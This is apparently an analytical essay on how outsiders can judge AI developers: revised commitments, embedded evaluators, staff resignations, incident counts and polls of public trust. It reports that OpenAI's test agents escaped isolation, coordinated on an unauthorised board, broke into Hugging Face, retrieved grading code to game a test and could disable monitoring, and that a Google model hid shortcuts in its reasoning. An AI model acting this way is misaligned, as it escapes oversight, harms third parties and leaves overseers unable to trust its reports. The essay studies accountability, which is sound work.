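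Both sides have a point. A company that announces it will no longer keep a promise is being honest, but it has still let down anyone who relied on the promise. The damage is smaller if the company stated prominently at the start when it might change its mind, and if it gives notice before the promise becomes hard to keep. Anthropic did revise its policy before its models reached the higher levels, but because it expected the requirements at those levels to be burdensome or impossible to meet alone.

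In place of its old pledge to pause, Anthropic now promises to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and it has set public safety goals that it says are not "hard commitments". Outsiders can easily check whether a report has appeared, but they could hardly check the pledge to pause. The share of promises Anthropic keeps may therefore rise, even though the promise it gave up would have restrained it more.

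If critics treat an open revision as no better than a broken promise, companies will have less reason to be open about their revisions. They are not very open now. Zhu studied eight revisions that companies had explained, for example in a list of changes or a blog post. For 64% of the important changes, a reader could not have learned from the explanation what had changed and in which direction. Companies mentioned about half of these changes vaguely and the rest not at all. OpenAI, for example, weakened its promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" to an optional clause, and did not include this among the 12 changes it listed.

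Companies failed to explain 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one. If a vague mention counts as an explanation, the figures fall to 33% and 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So companies seem to describe weakened commitments more vaguely than strengthened ones, but they are about equally likely to mention them. Zhu's results depend on coding by versions of Claude, a model made by one of the companies in the study. Zhu checked the disputed cases himself, but no other person coded the changes independently.

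Companies could solve much of this by publishing a redline, a copy of the new document that marks every change. Anthropic has published redlines for five revisions but not for the largest, version 3.0.

### Companies that promise little

Counting only broken promises would rank DeepSeek above OpenAI. DeepSeek signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, so it could not break them. It also has not published a safety framework, so it has no thresholds to weaken or pledge to pause that it could drop. OpenAI came first in Wang and colleagues' study but still missed five of the 30 points.

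The share of promises kept has a similar flaw. A company that made two easy promises and kept both would score 100%, well ahead of Elm, which kept nine. Companies that wanted a good score would learn to promise only what they already do.

An investigator can avoid this by starting with a list of promises that every developer ought to make, such as completing outside safety tests before releasing a model. The investigator would then report how many of these promises each company had made, how many were checkable by outsiders, and how many the company had kept. DeepSeek's missing promises would count as gaps instead of disappearing from the total. Choosing the list would involve judgement, as choosing indicators for a scorecard does, but no company could improve its result by promising less.

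## Evidence from outside examiners, staff and incidents

Much of the evidence that would show whether a company kept its promises, such as Anthropic's training records, is inside the company. Outsiders can still learn what happens there if an examiner inspects the company, employees describe what they saw, or something goes wrong in public.

### What an audit can add

A developer cannot publish all of its evidence, because some of it is users' private data or would help criminals. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, Avin, Belfield and colleagues (2021) recommended an approach from other industries, in which an auditor sees the restricted information and then either vouches for the company's claims or publishes the findings with private details removed.

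Avin and colleagues say audits work only if people have reason to trust the auditor and companies that fail face consequences. Auditors therefore need strong incentives to report accurately, and protection when they raise concerns. They also need records to inspect, but in 2021 the industry had no general standard for which training and testing records developers should keep.

The paper mostly leaves aside a company's motives, which are as hard for an auditor to observe as for anyone else.

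### Who sets the terms

In autumn 2026 two developers announced arrangements for embedded assessors, who are outside evaluators with continuing access inside a company and agreed terms on what they may publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for staff of METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers could lose control of their most advanced AI. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, a workspace, and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk teams.

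OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes many of the terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Broad access to internal tools and information | A set task for each assessor |
| Money | METR takes no payment, but uses Anthropic's models free | METR takes no payment; OpenAI gives Apollo tools and computing |
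| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in predefined categories, and decides what falls into each | OpenAI can ask for them to protect confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion |
| Veto or delay | No veto | OpenAI can request a delay |
| What staff say | Anthropic encourages staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish it |
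| Reports | An assessment and a review in November | Apollo has promised two from a four-month pilot |

The difference in scope may matter most. OpenAI asked METR to look for misbehaviour in its largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards. METR sets its own priorities within that run, but it would miss a problem in a smaller run. Mowshowitz argues that these terms fall short of a pledge by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

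Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also cites a news report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. A firm that hopes for such an offer has a reason to please the buyer, but the reported refusal suggests that Goodfire's independence is real.

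METR assesses AI companies but accepts no money from them, nor gifts from employees of the leading ones. It relies on donations, and its *Updates* page reports commitments of about $71 million over six months in 2026, so it could financially withstand losing a developer's goodwill.

However, METR could not do its work without access granted by the companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes how this dependence affected it. Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its private information. METR removed some supporting details at companies' request without telling readers each time. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. The right to withdraw silently is the most serious problem for anyone comparing companies, because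 readers see only those that stayed to the end.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have to step aside. By Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR nearly fails the last criterion because it relies on companies for both access and free use of their models.

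### What METR published about Anthropic

Several of METR's reports have contradicted Anthropic, which suggests that METR is not too close to the company to criticise it. In May METR (2026) found that an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about models that automate AI research, and METR expected the company to revise the text. In its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic had set as an early warning.

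An assessor who only wanted to please Anthropic would have left that out. These findings are good evidence that METR is willing to embarrass Anthropic moderately, but weaker evidence of what either organization would do if METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to use at all.

Redactions are a bigger problem for readers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.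 METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been redacted, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from that assessment. The terms it announced in October are narrower. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, quotes examples of what Anthropic may now redact, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. The assessment began in August, before the announcement, which may explain its broader terms. If Anthropic redacts just as much from the next report, the narrower terms will have made little difference.

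Financial auditors can give a one-line opinion because accounting rules define what it means. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control, and that companies do not make standardised claims for an auditor to check. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that outsiders need to see the evidence itself. When Anthropic redacts most of the best evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, with no agreed standards to check it against.

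### How examiners of banks and accounts have failed

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the government examiners stationed inside large banks. A bank cannot send those examiners home or limit them to one department, and regulators can order the bank to make changes. METR has no such power, but it publishes its findings, while bank examiners keep most of theirs confidential.

Legal power over a company has not always been enough to make it fix known problems. Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 with 31 unresolved warnings from its supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks had. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded in its *Review of the Federal Reserve's Supervision and Regulation of Silicon Valley Bank* that supervisors had not made the bank fix its problems quickly enough. The supervisors had already found many of the faults, so better access to the bank would not have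 helped much.

Financial auditors have a different weakness, since the companies they audit pay them. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing Enron, an American energy company, and $27 million for consulting and other work. It approved accounts that concealed large debts, and Enron went bankrupt in 2001. Congress then banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, but those companies still pay for the audits.

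An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much it can matter who chooses, pays and checks an auditor. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied 473 factories. For a random half, they assigned auditors by lottery, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

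AI developers could pay into a similar fund, and someone other than the developer could choose the assessor and have a second team repeat some of the tests. Repeating tests would be harder than in Gujarat, because there is an agreed method for measuring pollution. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI platform Hugging Face, warned in October that evaluators' inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare, EconoTimes reports. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators, including with funding.

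### Staff who speak out

Employees may know things that an assessor would need months to discover. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety (2026), covered the resignation and also reported the view of Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. Hubinger personally put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, but judged current models to be low-risk.

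By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned too and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when needed (Digital Market Reports, 2026, *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*).

The speakers' jobs make some of these statements better evidence than others. Someone who led the writing of safety reports is well placed to know whether the reports left out bad results. But an investigator cannot check the judgement that a culture is "broken". A claim that managers had removed a particular test from a particular report would be more useful because it could be checked. Coxon's job gave first-hand knowledge of how Anthropic behaves, but well-informed people inside the company disagree about the forecast of extinction.

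Self-selection makes resignations hard to interpret. Satisfied employees rarely announce that they are staying, and any large company employs a few people who think it is reckless. In the invented example below, everyone with serious concerns decides independently whether to speak up.

| Company | Staff with serious concerns | Chance that each speaks publicly | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
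| Careful | 10 | 10% | 65% |
| Reckless | 100 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| Reckless, with contracts that discourage criticism | 100 | 1% | 63% |

A public resignation is about one and a half times as likely at the reckless company as at the careful one, so a single case should change opinion only slightly. If the reckless company can frighten its staff into silence, the ratio falls to about 1 and the resignation is no evidence. The number of people who leave would be more informative, but contracts can reduce that number too.

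In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. One former researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused, expecting to give up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI dropped the threat and released most former staff from the promise. Kokotajlo's criticism was stronger evidence because he expected to lose so much for the freedom to make it, although a sincere critic can still be mistaken.

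Owning shares can also discourage employees from speaking out, even without a contract, because they lose money if a warning frightens investors. A statement like Hubinger's is therefore more surprising than praise would be. But it is not purely against the company's interest, because talk of extinction also makes the technology sound powerful.

An assessor could avoid most of the self-selection by anonymously surveying a random sample of employees. The questions should be about facts, such as whether a manager had overruled a safety test in the past year. The sample should include people who left recently, since a company whose most worried staff have resigned will look better in a survey of those who remain.

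Apollo would find it difficult to report the results of such a survey at OpenAI, because it may not publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. This rule keeps rumours out of Apollo's reports, but it also gives OpenAI control over testimony that is useful because it is independent of the company. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can still report the refusal and explain how it limits Apollo's conclusions.

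### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of experimental AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human direction. The agents escaped a test environment that OpenAI had meant to isolate and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the intrusion lasted about two and a half days. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets.

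Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, dates OpenAI's first announcement to 21 July. According to Fortune (2026), the company published a 37-page technical account on 26 August, the same day that METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis.

For METR's outside analysis, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), three people spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The company had concluded that the agents were after the answers to a cybersecurity test. METR, which could study the agents' reasoning, thought they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored.

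OpenAI still decided how much the investigators could see, though it redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the cases they noted. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, according to Redwood Research's copy of the report. That period excludes an episode OpenAI has described from 19 July, in which five agents ran commands on OpenAI's research computers and retrieved private grading code. According to The Decoder, METR believes a thorough investigation needs complete transcripts, interviews with staff, searches of the training data and the ability to run the models again. After an American plane crash, a government board has the legal power to investigate, so the airline cannot choose the investigators or set their dates.

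On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. He alleges that the company ignored warning signs, failed to monitor its experiments adequately and misled the public about its safety practices. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state wants a court to order changes, impose penalties and make OpenAI surrender any profits from the alleged violations. OpenAI disputes how the state has presented the case. A spokesman told Boone that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. OpenAI also says that it has published detailed reports, isolated its tests better and added monitoring.

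If every developer has the same problem, the break-in is poor evidence that OpenAI is worse than its competitors. It is still evidence about OpenAI's competence and a reason to doubt that its competitors could contain similar agents. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents.

The break-in alone does not show that OpenAI was dishonest. Showing that requires comparing what the company knew with what it said. A lawsuit is well suited to this because a court, unlike an embedded assessor, can compel a company to hand over documents and make its staff testify under oath. But a state that sues selects the evidence that helps its case, so the complaint needs to be read alongside OpenAI's defence.

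### Why a count of incidents can mislead

According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) also reports an allegation that OpenAI refused to give investigators details of all the incidents it knew about.

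Two invented companies, Fir and Hazel, show what incomplete reporting does to a comparison.

| | Fir | Hazel |
|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents | 10 | 20 |
| Share reported | 90% | 20% |
| Incidents the public sees | 9 | 4 |
| Tasks carried out by its agents | 1 million | 10 million |
| Actual incidents per million tasks | 10 | 2 |

Counting public reports would make Fir look more than twice as bad as Hazel, although Fir had half as many incidents. Dividing each visible count by the share reported would recover the true figures (9 / 0.9 = 10 for Fir and 4 / 0.2 = 20 for Hazel), but outsiders rarely know that share. The last two rows reverse the ranking again, because Hazel's agents did ten times as much work and each task was therefore less likely to go wrong. A single count of incidents doesn't measure Fir's greater honesty or Hazel's better control of its agents.

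Companies also cannot report what they fail to notice. In October METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, which describes three weeks of testing by one of its employees and one from Redwood Research. They found several weaknesses. When they started, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs at all. It now monitors every such run for its most capable models, so its count of incidents may well rise even if its agents behave no worse.

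To estimate how many incidents a company misses, an embedded assessor could use a method biologists use to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of a second catch is marked. For example, if a company's monitoring finds 30 incidents, an assessor's separate search finds 20, and 12 are on both lists, then the company found 12 of the assessor's 20, or 60%. If it also found 60% of all incidents, the total is 30 / 0.6 = 50, and 12 of those are on neither list.

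The method assumes that an incident found in one search is no more likely to turn up in the other. In practice, both searches will catch the obvious incidents and miss the subtle ones. This makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low, so 50 is better read as a minimum. The company and the assessor would also have to agree on what counts as an incident. Otherwise, one list might include every blocked attempt to open a forbidden file and the other only successful break-ins.

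### What candour shows

Avin and colleagues wrote that companies keep quiet about incidents because reporting them damages their reputations and they cannot be sure that competitors will report theirs. The California case gives other developers another reason to keep quiet. Boone reports that Bonta cited OpenAI's own disclosure that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

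An admission is good evidence of honesty when it harms the company and outsiders would probably not have found out otherwise. OpenAI's announcement of the July attack fails the second condition, because Hugging Face knew that somebody had broken in. The incidents that only OpenAI knew about were a better test, and California alleges that the company kept most of them from the public.

In October Google reported in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that it had accidentally penalised a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them then rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Outsiders probably wouldn't have discovered this mistake, so disclosing it is evidence of Google's honesty. That evidence is weaker because the result supports Google's existing policy of not penalising what models write in their reasoning. The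 disclosure also doesn't show competence, since a more careful company might have avoided the error.

Avin and colleagues suggested letting developers report incidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulators require reports. American pilots have had a similar system since 1976, when NASA began collecting confidential accounts of their mistakes. Anonymity makes people more willing to report and helps the industry learn, but people can't use a report to judge a company if the company's name has been removed.

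Compulsory reporting names the developer, but it works only if hiding an incident costs more than admitting it. If an admission costs a company $5 million in lost sales and legal fees, and a hidden incident has a 10% chance of coming out, concealment costs $500,000 on average. A fine for concealment would make admission cheaper only if it exceeded $45 million, since the company would then face a 10% chance of losing more than $50 million, or more than $5 million on average. California already requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the maximum fine for failing to do so is $1 million, the same as for violating a safety framework.

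## Whether public trust follows the evidence about companies

If the public's trust in AI developers is well placed, it should go mainly to the companies with better records. Scorecards, promises and outside examiners give only a rough picture of those records. But several pollsters now ask about companies by name, so an investigator can check whether the most trusted companies also have the best grades.

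### What the company ratings consist of

The Axios Harris Poll 100 is a yearly ranking of corporate reputations in the US. For the 2026 edition, The Harris Poll asked 6,226 Americans which two companies had the best reputations and which two had the worst (Axios, 2026). A second sample of 18,523 people then rated the 100 companies named most often. Respondents rated only companies they said they were familiar with, and each company's score is based on 325 respondents.

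Axios reported that Anthropic ranked 15th and OpenAI 68th for reputation. In *Which companies have the best and worst reputations, according to Americans?*, Giles (2026) adds that Google's parent company, Alphabet, received a "very good" score, while people thought less of Meta and X.

Trust is one part of the Harris score, which also covers a company's character, business trajectory and relevance. The chipmaker Nvidia came first overall in 2024 but eighth for trust, according to Axios' *Americans don't trust social media companies with AI* (2024). A company can therefore rise in the ranking because people expect it to make money.

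Morning Consult asks only about trust, and respondents can say they don't know. The table combines Laughlin's US results for March and April 2026, a March survey of 2,187 registered voters from *What Do Americans Know About Big Tech and AI Companies?* (Alvarez, Clark and Halsey, 2026), and the July scores from the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index. Net trust is again trust minus distrust.

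| Company (and brand, if different) | Voters who have heard of the company | No opinion of the brand | Net trust | Share who trust it, among those with an opinion | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google (Gemini) | 96% | 47% | 23 | 72% | 2.01 |
| OpenAI | 74% | 44% | 9 | 58% | 2.28 |
| Meta (Meta AI) | At least 92% | 32% | 8 | 56% | 1.32 |
| Anthropic | 47% | 73% | 8 | 65% | 2.66 |
| DeepSeek | 42% | 68% | 0 | 50% | 0.47 |
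| xAI | 15% | 80% | About −2 | About 45% | 0.65 |

Many of these opinions are probably based on little knowledge of the companies. A fifth of Morning Consult's respondents gave an opinion of xAI, although only 15% of the voters in the other survey had heard of it. The two surveys covered different populations, but some people may have been judging an unfamiliar name.

Trust scores also depend on whether a survey names the company or its product. ChatGPT's net trust in the US was twice OpenAI's (18 against 9). Morning Consult's figures for Google and Meta are for products, while those for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are for companies, which may put those three at a disadvantage.

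Caliber's *Few People Trust AI* reports ratings from 1,177 Americans in September 2025. Caliber sells reputation research to companies, and its "Trust & Like Score" mixes trust with liking. Scores ranged from 61 out of 100 for Meta to 81 for Cohere, a Canadian developer. Caliber concluded that smaller companies are more trusted. But fewer than one in ten respondents had heard of Cohere's model, Command, and most of those who had probably chose to use it. The smaller companies' high ratings also don't match their safety grades. Cohere came last in SaferAI's assessment of safety frameworks, and Mistral, another small company with a high Caliber rating, came last in the AI Safety Index.

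### Trust compared with safety grades

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. With *n* companies and no ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where *d* is the difference between a company's two ranks.

The order by net trust is Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, DeepSeek, xAI. (Anthropic and Meta both round to 8, but Laughlin lists Meta first.) The order by safety score is Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek. Anthropic's ranks differ by 3, Google's by 2, OpenAI's by 0 and the other three companies' by 1 each. The squared differences add up to 16, so ρ = 1 − 96/210 = 0.54.

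Six companies are too few to establish much, even though this looks like moderate agreement. Of the 720 possible orders, 107 would agree with the safety ranking at least this well, so a random order would do so about one time in seven. If its net trust had been a fraction of a point higher, Anthropic would have overtaken Meta and the correlation would have been 0.71.

Other reasonable choices also change the result, such as which Future of Life Institute edition to use. The December 2025 edition came out before the poll, and xAI was still ahead of Meta in it.

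| Measure of trust | Correlation with July 2026 grades | Correlation with December 2025 grades |
|---|---|---|
| Net trust among all adults | 0.54 | 0.37 |
| Share who trust the company, among those with an opinion | 0.77 | 0.66 |

A writer could report 0.77 to argue that the public judges companies well, or 0.37 to cast doubt on that. The higher figures come from leaving out people with no opinion, which moves Anthropic from fourth place to second. This seems fairer to little-known companies, but the people who remain are not typical of the public. The Harris ranking also leaves out people who don't know a company, and it too puts Anthropic above OpenAI.

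All four correlations are positive, which is mildly encouraging. But because the AI Safety Index relies heavily on what companies disclose, even a perfect correlation with it could mean only that the public favours companies that publish a lot.

People may also have reached similar rankings for reasons unrelated to safety. Meta and X already had poor reputations in 2024, which Axios attributed to disenchantment with social media. xAI shares an owner with X, so this disenchantment could have put Meta and xAI below Google and OpenAI even if nobody had considered how the companies test their models.

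Satisfaction with the products is another possible reason. ACSI's *As AI Use Grows, Americans Worry About Losing Human Interaction* (2026) gives satisfaction scores of 76 for Gemini, 73 for both Claude and ChatGPT, and 71 for xAI's Grok. Apart from the tie, the four companies rank in the same order on trust among people who have an opinion of them. The satisfaction scores are close together, but they match trust at least as well as the safety grades do.

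Changes over time help separate the effect of a company's conduct from that of its long-standing fame. Between April 2025 and April 2026, net trust rose by 6 points for Gemini and 1.4 for Anthropic. It fell by 1.5 for DeepSeek, 2.2 for OpenAI, 5 for Meta AI and 5.5 for xAI. Between the last two editions of the AI Safety Index, Meta improved most and Google's score slipped slightly. The correlation between changes in trust and changes in index scores is −0.03, which gives no sign that trust follows the grades. This is weak evidence, because the periods overlap only partly and the sample is just as small.

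### Republicans and Democrats on the same company

OpenAI's Harris score was 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and by 2026 the gap had grown to 12 points. The average gap for the ten highest-scoring companies in 2026 was only 2.3 points, according to The Harris Poll's *The 2026 Axios Harris Poll 100 Corporate Reputation Rankings* (2026).

The change is probably too large to be chance. If about 110 of OpenAI's 325 raters belonged to each party and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error would be about 5 points for each year's gap between the parties and about 7.5 points for the change between years. However, Axios singled out OpenAI as the leading example, and the most striking result among 100 companies is likely to be partly due to chance. The Harris Poll also changed its formula in 2026. It says scores moved by only 0.1 points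 on average, but the change could be larger for one company or one party.

Supporters of both parties were judging the same company. If its honesty, competence and reliability deserved one particular score, the 12-point gap means that at least one group was wrong by 6 points or more. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta, X and TikTok, whose businesses are very different, in the two years when Donald Trump returned to the presidency and embraced the AI industry. This suggests that people take cues from their party and rate companies partly by which side seems to favour them.

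One reply is that Democrats and Republicans want different things. The Harris Poll found that Democrats are more likely to expect AI to destroy more jobs than it creates. A Democrat who gives OpenAI a lower score over job losses and a Republican who gives it a higher one for strengthening the American economy could agree about everything the company has done. Because the Harris score covers so much besides trust, no single value would be correct for both of them. Worry about jobs would also affect the whole industry at once, so the shared shift does not rule out this explanation.

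The two groups may also know different facts. Alvarez and colleagues found that Democrats were 10 points more likely than Republicans to have heard of OpenAI and 20 points more likely to have heard of Anthropic. People who follow different news could respond sensibly to what they hear and still differ widely in how much they trust the companies.

Anthropic may be a counterexample to party cues. Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products after the company refused to allow uses in fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans (The Washington Times, 2026). If Republicans followed their president, they should have rated Anthropic much lower than Democrats did, yet the gap was 1 point. But the ratings were collected only until 3 March, so some people may have answered before they heard about the order. Anthropic was also new to the ranking, so there were no earlier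 ratings to compare. If Republicans used to rate it higher than Democrats did, as they now do other AI companies, the dispute could have closed that gap.

Other surveys show a smaller or different divide. In Laughlin's data, Democrats' average net trust in ten AI brands fell from above 12 in October 2025 to 7.4 in April 2026, while Republicans' stayed near 18. But Gallup found that Republicans' trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 41% to 35% between 2025 and 2026, the largest fall of any political group. A survey by Anthropic found little partisan division on most questions about AI. Party may matter more in questions that name companies than in questions about AI or business in general.

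Party cues probably explain part of OpenAI's 12-point gap, but the Harris data cannot show how much. A pollster could learn more by asking members of both parties to predict something specific, such as whether OpenAI would publish the results of a failed safety test. Respondents could reasonably disagree about that if they had different information, but not merely because they had different values.

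### Whether people who know more judge differently

Low trust doesn't seem to come mainly from ignorance, since people who say they know the most about AI are not much more trusting than adults overall. Gallup's *Americans Express Real Concerns About Artificial Intelligence* describes a spring 2024 survey of 5,835 adults, 9% of whom called themselves extremely knowledgeable about AI. Nearly seven in ten of this group had little or no trust in businesses to use it responsibly, compared with 77% of all adults.

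In the knowledgeable group, 22% thought AI did more good than harm, compared with 13% of all adults, although 31% in each group thought it did more harm than good. People who know more about AI seem to see more benefit in it, but to trust the businesses that use it only slightly more.

However, people rated their own knowledge rather than being tested on it. Men were more likely than women to call themselves at least somewhat knowledgeable (72% versus 57%). Men also trust AI brands more than women do in Laughlin's data, so gender rather than knowledge may explain part of the small difference in trust.

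Just Capital's *People Worry AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) found that 78% of the people who use AI most supported pausing or slowing AI development to evaluate each new model more carefully, compared with 72% of all Americans.

None of these surveys shows whether knowledgeable people are better at telling good companies from bad ones. To find out, a pollster would need to test respondents on facts about AI developers, ask them to rate each company, and compare the ratings of high and low scorers with the companies' records.

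### Better tests

If people respond to evidence about a company, a documented breach should lower their trust in it by more than their trust in companies that were not involved. Morning Consult surveys people every day, so it may already have the data to compare trust in OpenAI before and after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Subtracting the change in trust in Google over the same weeks would remove most of the effect of any general change in mood about AI. The pollster should also ask respondents whether they had heard about the break-in.

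Digiday reports a comparison of this kind, based on online discussion of Anthropic's refusal and the deal OpenAI then signed. Anthropic's score for positive discussion rose from 61.2 to 63.9, while OpenAI's fell from 55.5 to 49.3, a loss of 8.9 points relative to Anthropic. But people who post online are not a representative sample of the public, and the dispute involved both companies, so neither company's score shows what would have happened without it. Whether OpenAI did anything wrong by signing also depends on values, so a broken promise to publish test results would be a clearer case.

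People might also trust a company less after any bad headline, whether or not the accusation was true. Researchers could test this by giving a random third of respondents an audit that found a company had kept its safety promises, another third an audit that found it had broken several, and the rest nothing. If trust rose after the good audit and fell after the bad one, people would be using the findings. If it rose after both, they would be responding only to the fact that someone had audited the company.

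With about 400 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the share who trust the company. Researchers could also check whether Republicans and Democrats respond alike, though that would take a much larger sample. The experiment would show whether people can use evidence they are given, but researchers would have to poll people after a real breach to learn whether they do so in ordinary life.

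Forecasts would be the most direct test of whether trust is well placed. Researchers could list dozens of promises that fall due in the next year, ask people how likely the company is to keep each one, and score the forecasts after the deadlines pass. The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error, is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the company keeps the promise and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gave a kept promise an 80% chance would score 0.04, and lower scores are better.

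In the invented example below, one company keeps 90% of its promises and another keeps 50%.

| Forecast for the reliable company | Forecast for the unreliable company | Average forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 0.17 |
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 0.21 |
| 50% | 90% | 70% | 0.33 |

An ordinary poll would report the same 70% for all three forecasters. The Brier score shows that only the first can tell the companies apart, and that the third would have done better by giving them all the same forecast. With dozens of promises, the result would also depend much less on the rank of a single company. But this method would cover only promises that outsiders can check, so it could not show whether people are right about what companies do in private.
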